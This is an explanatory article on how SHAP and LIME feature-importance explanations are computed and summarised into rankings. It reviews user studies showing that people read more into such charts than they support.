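# How the presentation of explanations affects judgements of which features a model relies on

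## What feature-importance explanations show

A feature-importance explanation describes how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to the model's output, usually as a chart or a list of numbers. Many models in finance and medicine are too complicated to read directly, so developers use these explanations to find out what a model has learned, look for faults in it and describe it to colleagues.

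The same feature-importance numbers can be shown as one ranking or several, as a single figure per feature or a full distribution, and for one case or thousands. Researchers have run experiments, mostly between 2020 and 2023, to test whether the presentation changes what people believe about a model, how sure they are of that belief, and whether they act on it. Those experiments require some knowledge of what the numbers mean.

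### One loan application

A model, in this setting, is a formula that a computer has fitted to past records so that it can make predictions about new ones. A feature is one input to that formula. Suppose a lender's model uses three features to predict the chance, in percent, that an applicant will repay a loan:

prediction = 57 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt + 1 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars. The average applicant earns 40, owes 12 and has held the same job for 5 years, so the average prediction is 70. One applicant's prediction is 60. Each attribution is the number of points by which one feature raised or lowered her prediction.

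| Feature | Average applicant | This applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $30,000 | −5 |
| Debt | $12,000 | $20,000 | −8 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 8 | +3 |

The average prediction plus the attributions equals this applicant's prediction: 70 − 5 − 8 + 3 = 60. These attributions are a local explanation because they concern a single case. For a model that adds up weighted features, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives each attribution as the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

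An attribution therefore always depends on what the applicant is compared with. If the lender's other applicants owed $25,000 on average, the same $20,000 debt would have an attribution of +5, even though the applicant and the formula were unchanged.

### How SHAP and LIME obtain attributions

In most models, the effect of one feature can depend on another. If the effect of debt depends on income, for example, no single weight describes it. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed the literature up to May 2022 and found that two methods for explaining such models, SHAP and LIME, were widely used in experiments with people.

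In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the average one. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the features and averages each feature's changes.

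The order matters whenever features interact. Suppose a different lender takes 16 points off for anyone who has both a low income and a high debt. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have a high debt, and the two are unrelated, so a quarter of applicants lose 16 points and the average loss is 4. For an applicant with both, learning her income first raises the expected loss from 4 to 8, and then learning her debt raises it from 8 to 16. In this order, income accounts for 4 points and debt for 8. Learning her debt first reverses these amounts. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns −6 to each feature. The two values add up to −12 because she loses 12 points more than the average applicant.

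In symbols, the attribution $\phi_i$ of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr], \qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any subset of it that leaves out feature $i$. The vertical bars count the members of a set, and the exclamation mark is the factorial. $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case to explain, $X$ is a case drawn at random, and $x_S$ and $X_S$ are their values for the features in $S$. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so $v(S)$ is the prediction to expect from someone who knows only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The sum rule from the loan example holds for every model:

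$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i .$$

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so software often samples them instead of using them all. Two runs can then give slightly different attributions for the same case. This is one source of attribution uncertainty, or doubt about the value of a single attribution. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute the values exactly for models built from decision trees.

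Attributions also depend on how $v(S)$ handles the unknown features. Suppose the lender's model ignores postcode, but postcode is correlated with income. Under the definition above, learning an applicant's postcode changes the expected prediction, so postcode can receive an attribution even though the model never uses it. A common alternative fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and then an unused feature always gets zero. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on how $v$ is defined, which matters for any claim about which features a model "relies on".

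LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of one case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and run the model on each copy. They then fit a simple weighted sum to the outputs, in which copies close to the original count for more:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z,z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

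$\xi(x)$ is the explanation of case $x$, the formula $g$ in the set $G$ of weighted sums that makes the expression smallest. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of altered copies. Each copy is written both as $z$, the form the model takes as input, and as $z'$, a list with a one for each word that remains and a zero for each word that is missing. $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of a copy, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that rules out any formula with more than a chosen number of words. The weights in $\xi(x)$ are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the sum rule, so a reader cannot treat LIME's numbers as exact shares of a prediction.

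### From single cases to a global ranking

Running SHAP on every case in a dataset yields thousands of attributions for each feature, and this full set is the feature's attribution distribution. To get a global ranking, software usually drops the plus and minus signs, averages what remains, and sorts the features by the result:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr| ,$$

where $I_j$ is the importance of feature $j$, $n$ is the number of cases and $\phi_j^{(k)}$ is the feature's attribution in case $k$. Without the absolute value, positive and negative attributions would cancel. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers in 2020, and all ten used such rankings somewhere in their work.

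The mean absolute attribution doesn't show how a feature's influence is spread across applicants. Suppose a larger version of the loan model adds 18 points for homeowners, who are half of all applicants, and subtracts 50 for a past bankruptcy, which one applicant in ten has. Home ownership then has an attribution of +9 for homeowners and −9 for everyone else. Bankruptcy has an attribution of −45 for applicants who have been bankrupt and +5 for the rest. Both features have a mean absolute attribution of 9, so they tie in the ranking, although home ownership has a moderate effect on every applicant's score and bankruptcy has a large effect on only a few.

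Okeson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. Capital gain ranked third, with a mean absolute attribution of 0.73, but it was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, and yet were in the top three for 34%. (They also ranked the features by other summaries of the same attributions.)

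A bar chart, one of a few standard displays, can show the attributions for one case, with bars to the left and right of zero, or a global ranking, with one bar for each feature's mean absolute attribution. The global chart doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, or how much its attribution varies between cases. In the loan example, home ownership and bankruptcy would have bars of equal length.

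A beeswarm plot shows how each feature's attributions are distributed across cases. Each feature has a row containing one dot per case. The dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value. Dots pile up where many cases share an attribution. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people and 79 features. Many medical tests, including some with low global importance, had long tails to the right, which came from a small number of people with abnormal results and a much higher predicted risk. The width of a row shows how much attributions vary between people, not how uncertain they are, so a row can be wide even when every attribution is known exactly.

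The dependence plot shows a single feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis, again with one dot per case. For the first loan model, the dots for debt would form a straight line. In the mortality model, people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 had quite different attributions for it, because the model added more risk for high blood pressure at a young age. None of these displays shows what the model would do if an input changed, as partial dependence plots and counterfactuals do.

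### What "important" can mean

Someone who says that debt is important to the lender's model may mean that it mattered for this applicant. The attribution of −8 to her debt is evidence for that, though it depends on the choice of $v$ and the comparison group. It is not evidence about whether debt mattered for other applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that are important overall may not be important in a given case, and vice versa.

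The speaker may instead mean that debt matters for most applicants. Establishing this requires the distribution of attributions, or a count of the cases in which the feature mattered, because a feature can have a long bar in a global ranking without mattering in most cases, as the bankruptcy and capital gain examples show. Or the speaker may mean that debt matters greatly for a few people. This can be true of a feature near the bottom of the ranking, and it may be the most useful of these claims for somebody checking a model for faults or unfairness.

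An attribution cannot by itself show that debt causes people to default, because it describes only the model. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", part of the message header, which happened to occur almost only in the atheism messages. The word raised the model's output even though it has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs.

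The sign of an attribution can also mislead. In an example in *cc-Shapley* (2026), a model predicts diabetes from blood glucose and the carbohydrates in a patient's breakfast. High carbohydrate values get negative attributions because a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high glucose reading, which makes diabetes less likely. Anyone who read the chart as health advice would wrongly conclude that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

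Such readings also appear in published applied papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several, including the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. In the loan example, the debt attribution is −8, but another $1,000 of debt would lower the prediction by only one point. A causal conclusion about the world needs a separate causal model with its own assumptions.

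### What the experiments measure

Experiments on explanations measure several things about the people who read the explanations, and papers sometimes use different words for the same thing.

| Outcome | What it is | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure a person says they are of a claim | "I am 90% sure that debt matters most to this model" |
| Correctness | Whether the claim is true of the model | Debt does have the largest mean absolute attribution |
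| Calibration | The match between certainty and correctness over many claims | Nine in ten of the claims made at 90% are true |
| Trust | An attitude towards the model | A loan officer rates the model as dependable |
| Reliance | Following the model's output, right or wrong | The officer rejects an applicant because the model did |

Rating scales measure how certain people are, but measuring whether they are correct requires a test with a known answer, such as asking them to predict the model's output for a new case or to pick out its most important features. Certainty and correctness can differ because people sometimes believe they understand a model better than they do, as Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers.

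For calibration, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use the expected calibration error. It sorts a person's $N$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by stated certainty and compares certainty with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average stated certainty. An error of zero means perfect calibration. Suppose a developer makes ten claims about a model at 90% certainty and ten at 60%, and six are right in each group. Her error is 0.15. If another chart then makes her 60% sure of all twenty, her error falls to zero, although she still has only twelve right and has learned nothing new about the model. If nine of the first ten claims had been right, the same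 drop in certainty would have made her calibration worse. So researchers who record only a fall in certainty cannot tell whether people came to judge the model better.

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse, partly because researchers have measured reliance and called it trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, describe two experiments on "trust". In one, on fake hotel reviews, trust was the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine, and explanations increased it. In the other, on university admissions, trust was a score on a questionnaire, and explanations made no difference. Scharowski and colleagues recommend using "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour. They also cite an older experiment whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of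 them.

One measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's. An officer who puts an applicant's chance at 80%, sees the model's estimate of 60% and settles on 70% has a weight of one half. This doesn't measure whether she was wise to move. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this by checking whether people accept the model's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. They found that there is still no agreed way to measure it.

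## What people conclude from a single explanation, and how sure they are

A borrower who sees an attribution of −8 for her debt learns that debt lowered her own prediction by 8 points. She may conclude that the same debt would lower any other applicant's prediction by 8 points. That is true of the simple loan formula, but it would be false of a model in which the effect of debt depended on income. She can't tell from one local explanation which kind of model the lender has.

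Experiments with lay and professional readers have repeatedly found that people infer more from an explanation than it supports. They mostly read correctly what it states, then fill in what it leaves out, often with almost as much certainty, and sometimes with just as much.

### Stated and unstated information

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested the two kinds of reading separately in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The researchers used only simple models, a logistic regression for 101 people and a decision tree for 99, so that they could guarantee that every explanation was accurate and any mistake came from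 the reader.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about "explicated" information, which can be determined from the explanation, and the other was about "unspecified" information, which can't. The feature-importance explanation, for example, was a global ranking with one bar per feature. It showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because such bars don't show the direction of a feature's effect.

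Participants were right about stated information in 85% of cases with a decision surface (a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary), 68% with feature importance, 53% with a counterfactual (the smallest change to a person's data that would alter the outcome), and 50% with a display of the model itself. On unstated information, they did best with counterfactuals, at 39%, and significantly worse with feature importance. They chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight on average, although it was the right answer four times.

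Some of these errors may come from prior knowledge more than from the charts. A person who agrees that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes may be relying on what is commonly known about diabetes, and the design can't distinguish that from a misreading of the bars.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Across all four explanations, they were somewhat more confident about stated information (72.4) than about unstated information (66.7). For feature importance, however, Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence, even though accuracy fell from 68% for stated information to below 39% for unstated information. People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the feature-importance chart were also more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't draw one. With stated information, people who answered correctly were more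 confident than those who answered incorrectly.

There is little evidence that the pattern arose because unsure people chose "cannot infer" as a way out. The least confident quarter of participants chose it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.88 for all participants.

The paper's title refers to a broader claim that easier explanations mislead more, but the evidence for this is weaker. Feature importance and the decision surface were the easiest to understand, but in the regression neither differed significantly from the display of the model itself on unstated information. Only counterfactuals did, though participants judged different statements for each explanation.

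### What readers put in the gaps

A wrong answer on a questionnaire doesn't show how the person arrived at it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) instead reports interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees looked at three kinds of explanation for one applicant, "Alex", whose score for a higher credit limit was 31: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for a single case would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

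After each explanation, the interviewees answered four questions about an applicant called Alex: which three features had the biggest impact on the score, whether a given feature raised or lowered it, which way the score would move if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four, but the interviewees rarely noticed. They also applied their conclusions about Alex to a second applicant.

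| Explanation | Conclusion that it doesn't support | Interviewees, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local attributions | The sign and size of an attribution show how changing the feature would move the score | 4 |
| Local attributions | The signs show what to change to get a better score | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The features in the smallest change mattered most to the current score | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value raised or lowered the score | 4 |
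| Counterfactual | Changing the feature further would keep moving the score the same way | 1 |
| ICE curves | The steepness or shape of a curve shows how important the feature is | 9 |
| ICE curves | The height of the curve at the current value shows the feature's contribution | 6 |
| ICE curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 |

One interviewee reasoned that features with negative attributions must have low values and should be increased. This reasoning fails for the borrower whose debt has an attribution of −8, because it implies that she should borrow more. A steep ICE curve is also a poor guide to importance. In the loan formula, the line for income has the same slope for everyone, but income has an attribution of zero for anyone who earns the average amount.

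Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", after a term from software engineering. An explanation doesn't show the details of how it was made. Readers need some of those details to know what follows from it, so they make assumptions instead.

More information did not reliably correct the mistakes. When the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, the answer to every question was on the screen, but many still kept to one favourite explanation. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, found that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves were a valid way to rank features. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't help much either, because it never told people why the original explanation couldn't answer the question. Nine interviews are enough to identify mistakes people make, but not to estimate how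 common they are.

The researchers then built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It compares each question with a stored description of what the current explanation can establish. If the question goes beyond that, the chatbot tells the user why the current explanation isn't enough to answer it, then shows one that is.

An online study tested the Navigator chatbot with 316 people in six groups of 51 to 54. Each group worked with either local attributions or ICE curves, and had either no chatbot, a version that only pointed out the limits of the explanation, or the full Navigator. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. For six of these, the right answer was that the question couldn't be answered from the explanation.

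| Accuracy over all ten questions | Explanation alone | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local attributions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

With local attributions, accuracy on the four answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% when the chatbot pointed out limits, and to 80.4% with the full Navigator. Combined with the overall figures, these results imply that accuracy on the six unanswerable questions rose from about 37% to 50% and 73% respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising what the explanation left out.

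The chatbot may have taught people to pick "cannot tell" more freely, since it kept telling them that an explanation couldn't answer their question. But they also improved on answerable questions, where picking "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered their scores. Chatbot users also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes compared with 10 for the others, and the test came straight after the practice. The researchers didn't ask how sure participants were of their answers. The online experiment also had no group that received extra explanations without the warnings, so the finding that extra explanations alone are not enough still rests on the nine interviews.

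### From a few cases to the whole model

People also often generalise too far from a few cases to the model's overall behaviour. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) worked out how often such generalisations are true. In their example, a classifier labels sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP attribution of 0.48, while "for" had −0.02. After a few such cases, a reader may conclude that all highly polar words (those with a strongly positive or negative meaning) have a large influence and that words like "for" have none.

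To check a belief of this kind, Zhou and colleagues write it as a rule. The rule picks out certain words and predicts a range $b$ for their attributions. For a fixed range, two measures describe its quality:

$$\nu=\Pr\bigl[e(U)\in b \,\big|\, a(U)=1\bigr], \qquad \sigma=1-\Pr\bigl[e(U)\in b\bigr].$$

Here $U$ is a word drawn at random from the data, $e(U)$ is its attribution, and $a(U)=1$ means the rule applies to it. The validity $\nu$ is the share of words covered by the rule whose attributions fall inside the range. The sharpness $\sigma$ is high when few words of any kind have attributions inside the range, which makes the rule informative.

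Suppose the reader believes that every word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. This rule has a sharpness of 99.8%, but it is valid for only 3.1% of those words. For it to be valid 90% of the time, the range must widen to between −0.01 and 1, which lowers sharpness to 28.6%. The belief about unimportant words is valid more often but is still unreliable, since only 64% of stop words, such as "the" and "of", have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

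The 3.1% comes from a harsh test, since the rule treats the attribution of a single word as the minimum for all stronger words. Few readers would believe anything so exact. The study also had no participants; the researchers wrote down the rules they thought people would infer. But even when they derived rules from ten explanations instead of one, only one rule, a version of the stop-word rule, was valid more than 80% of the time.

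People may not notice that their general picture of a model is unreliable. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the tendency to overrate one's understanding of a complex system until one has to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who read SHAP attributions. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default. Colours showed how much each value had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could also load more requests or invent their own, so they had far more than one local explanation to learn from.

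Forty people took part in supervised video sessions and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| After this stage | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
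| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, people predicted the model's output for new requests. Supervised participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and online participants 2.66. Guessing would give 1.86. Taking the test did not lower their confidence. The online group's confidence ratings fell significantly only after they saw their results, when 72 of the 107 participants lowered them. The supervised group, who spent more time on every stage, had already lowered theirs after trying to put their understanding into words.

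Chromik and colleagues conclude that the participants had fallen for the illusion. The participants' ratings of their own understanding were certainly fragile, but a poor result on any hard test might lower such ratings. The online group had rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any attributions, so the attributions added less than half a point. And since everybody took the test after seeing the attributions, the study can't show whether they improved people's predictions.

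Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how the misunderstandings arose. They searched the table for rules that always held, and they noticed unusual cases. Some assumed that a feature's effect must run steadily in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Some found it hard to decide when an odd case justified a general conclusion. Colour and word length can also distort how people read an explanation, but people can make the mistakes these participants made even when they read the numbers correctly.

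### Professional readers

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company and then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each participant used charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives every feature its own curve and adds the curves together. Both tools offered global rankings of features, charts of single features and local explanations.

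Kaur and colleagues used the 1994 census data on income and built six common problems into the task. In one, they set age to 38, the average, for a tenth of the people with high incomes, which made predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed something wrong. On average, each found 2.5 of the six problems, yet their mean confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike, didn't know what caused it, and decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. Others trusted the tools because they were popular. The researchers describe this as over-trust and misuse, though two participants made little use of the tools.

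In the survey, about half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Few people in any group said they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tools, and about two thirds of all participants gave the model a high readiness rating. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis of the local explanations, and only 1.9% accurately described that of the global ranking.

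However, people who felt that they understood the charts were also better at reading them, with a correlation of 0.49. The reading questions covered information stated in the charts, such as which feature ranked third, so this agrees with what Xuan and colleagues later found for explicated information. More experienced participants also read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

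"Over-trust" is the researchers' interpretation of what people said and did. Every group worked with charts, so the study can't show that the tools made anyone more trusting. It does show that professionals can feel sure of charts whose numbers they can't explain. This matters for later experiments, such as Okeson and colleagues', that start from developers' answers to one standard SHAP ranking.

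### When a rough reading is good enough

People arguably don't need a perfect understanding of a model for most purposes. If a developer only needs to know whether a sentiment classifier responds to positive words in the right direction, looking at a few cases may be enough. Zhou and colleagues found that strongly positive words had an attribution of at least 0.01 about nine times in ten, so the rough belief about "memorable" was mostly right even though the precise one was nearly always wrong.

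Precision also takes time. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing a set of rules for each of two classifiers. Their nine rules for the sentiment classifier covered every word and were valid for 89% of them on new data, but the ranges were so wide that a random attribution would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time. A developer could reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the time.

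The experiments may also make readers seem wrong more often than they are. Xuan and colleagues (2026) counted it as a mistake to assume that a trend for Alex held for other applicants, but in a model like the simple loan formula, that assumption would be correct. The study's error rates therefore show how often people go beyond the evidence, whether or not their conclusions are true.

Reading too much into an explanation matters more for some tasks than for others. The rough belief that stop words don't count would mislead someone checking a classifier for irrelevant influences, because more than a third of stop words had an attribution outside the narrow range around zero. A borrower who wants a better score could do herself real harm by acting on whether her attributions are positive or negative. Readers also can't use their own certainty to judge when to look more closely, because the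 people who read too much into the feature-importance chart were more certain than those who didn't.

None of these studies measured how misreading an explanation affects real decisions. The closest evidence comes from Kaur and colleagues' survey, where people who read the charts less accurately rated the model as more ready for deployment, even after the researchers controlled for experience. This is a correlation, and the respondents did not face the consequences of deploying the model.

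## Several rankings made from the same attributions

A global ranking usually sorts features by their mean absolute attribution, but it could equally sort them by their most extreme attributions or by the number of people for whom they matter. Each choice can put a different feature at the top. In 2020, Okeson and colleagues showed seven developers four rankings of the same model's features. The developers became less sure of what the model had learned, even though they had had access to a chart of every feature's full attribution distribution from the start.

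All four rankings summarise the same set of SHAP attributions. SHAP and LIME can also rank a model's features differently, but that is because they calculate different attributions.

### Four summaries of a distribution

Okeson and colleagues use four summaries of a feature's attributions. One is the mean absolute attribution. With $\phi_j^{(k)}$ again standing for the attribution of feature $j$ in case $k$, and $n$ for the number of cases, the other three are:

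$$R_j=\max_k \phi_j^{(k)}-\min_k \phi_j^{(k)},$$

$$T_j=Q_{95}(\phi_j)-Q_{5}(\phi_j), \qquad F_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_j^{(k)}\le 3\bigr].$$

$R_j$ is the range, the difference between the feature's highest and lowest signed attributions. $T_j$ is the "typical range", the difference between the 95th percentile ($Q_{95}$) and the 5th ($Q_5$) of the same attributions. $F_j$ is the frequency with which the feature ranks in the top three. The software ranks the features in each case by the absolute size of their attributions. $r_j^{(k)}$ is the rank of feature $j$ in case $k$, and the bold 1 counts the case if that rank is third or better.

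| Summary | What a high value shows | What the summary can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | The feature moves predictions a lot on average | Whether it has a moderate effect on everyone or a large effect on a few |
| Range | The feature matters greatly in at least one case | How many such cases there are |
| Typical range | The feature's attributions vary widely even without the extremes | Large effects on fewer than about one case in twenty |
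| Frequency in the top three | The feature is often one of the main influences on a prediction | How large its effect is, and whether it often comes a close fourth |

Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are arbitrary. If they had chosen the 10th and 90th percentiles, or the top five features, some features would have ranked differently.

How often a feature ranks in the top three also depends heavily on which other features the model has. If a lender records income as both yearly and monthly figures, a model may use both and split the credit between them. This might halve the mean absolute attribution of each, but it could push both out of the top three in nearly every case. People easily miss such duplicates. When Kaur and colleagues put two versions of education into their census data, only 3 of the 11 data scientists they observed noticed the problem.

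### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a model has two features, A and B. A's attribution is +0.5 in 50 cases and −0.5 in the other 50. B's attribution is 0 in 92 cases, +8 in 4 and −8 in 4. With only two features, both are always in the top three, so the last row of the table counts the cases in which each feature has the larger attribution.

| Summary | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5 | 0.64 | B |
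| Range | 1 | 16 | B |
| Typical range | 1 | 0 | A |
| Cases with the largest attribution | 92 | 8 | A |

B's mean is 0.64 because eight attributions of size 8 add up to 64 over 100 cases. Its typical range is zero because the four lowest and four highest attributions lie outside the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves only zeros.

Neither order is wrong. A developer who wants to describe a typical prediction should start with A, while one looking for faults should probably start with B, because an effect that is absent from most cases and very large in a few may come from bad data.

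The order can depend on very few cases. Suppose two of B's large attributions, one positive and one negative, came from typing errors and become zero once someone corrects the data. B's mean absolute attribution falls to 0.48, so A now ranks above B on that measure, but B's range is still 16. The typical range can also change abruptly. If B had six large attributions at each end instead of four, its typical range would be 16 rather than 0.

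In the earlier loan example, home ownership and bankruptcy tied with a mean absolute attribution of 9, but the other summaries separate them. The range is 50 for bankruptcy and 18 for home ownership. Their typical ranges are also 50 and 18, because one applicant in ten has been bankrupt and the typical range leaves out only the lowest twentieth. However, home ownership has the larger attribution of the two for 90% of applicants.

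### Two real models

Okeson and colleagues made all four rankings for each of two models. One was the income model trained on the 1994 census data (the Adult dataset). The other used data from NHANES, a long-term US health study, to predict how far a person's risk of dying differs from the typical risk. Age had the highest mean absolute attribution in both models.

In the census model, weekly working hours and capital gain behave like A and B, with capital gain leading on mean absolute attribution and working hours leading on frequency in the top three. Capital loss moves even further between rankings. It is eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people in the training data had unusually high losses. A developer can't tell from the rankings whether those figures are mistakes or real losses, but she has a reason to check.

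In the health model, red blood cell count and white blood cell count both have a large range, but only white blood cell count also ranks highly by typical range. Okeson and colleagues infer that the white cell count matters for a sizeable group of people, whereas the red cell count's large range may come from outliers. The usual ranking alone doesn't show this distinction, which is useful for deciding whether to look at individual records or at a whole subgroup of patients.

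### What all four rankings leave out

Like the standard ranking, the other three don't show the direction of a feature's effect. A range of 16 could run from −16 to 0, from 0 to +16, or from −8 to +8. Some important features have no single direction at all, as Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, demonstrate with a model of two features:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\bigl(x_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr)+c\,x_2 .$$

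Here the features are independent, both have mean zero, and $x_1$ is distributed symmetrically around zero. SHAP's attributions are then the two terms of the formula. If $a$ is positive and large enough compared with $c$, $x_1$ ranks first. But the prediction rises when $x_1$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the straight line that best fits its effect is flat. A lender's model might treat age like this, giving the middle-aged one score and the young and old another. A developer who said that "age raises the score" would be wrong, however high age ranked.

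Kim and colleagues say that a ranking by size of attribution is still the common format for global explanations, and they propose a table to extend it. The table lists the features with the highest mean absolute attributions and gives each feature's weight, with a confidence interval, in a weighted sum that approximates the model's predictions. It also shows how closely the sum matches the model and how much the weights change across resamples of the cases. The confidence intervals are for the weights, so they don't measure uncertainty in the attributions. Kim and colleagues tried the table on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real datasets. These tests can show that it contains more information than a ranking, but not that people draw better conclusions from it.

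A more serious limitation is that a feature can have an attribution of zero in every case even though the model depends on it. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features, where all the data lie on a ring. The model's output clearly changes with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP attribution is zero at every point on the ring. Its mean absolute attribution, range and typical range are therefore zero too.

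This is possible because the most widely used version of SHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. It therefore runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together, such as points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points so that they cancel out the feature's real effect. They designed the example to prove that the problem can occur, and it doesn't show how often it does. The problem matters in practice because scientists increasingly discard features whose mean absolute attribution is small. The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, calculate the attributions for the shuffled data, and average their absolute values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard if this average is small.

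### Ten interviews, then seven developers

In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten people who built models in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. They wanted to learn how experienced users worked with explanation tools, and had not planned to study rankings. They recruited through mailing lists, message boards and referrals, and by writing to people who had blogged about or contributed to SHAP or a similar package, InterpretML. The interviewees had one to seven years' experience of machine learning, and nine had used SHAP.

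They described more than forty strategies, including scanning plots for outliers and asking experts in the subject about anything odd. They used the standard ranking to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features were the ones they expected, choose which features to study closely, and tell others what the model had learned. But one called ranking by importance a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some said the mean fails to reflect rare features that have a large influence when present.

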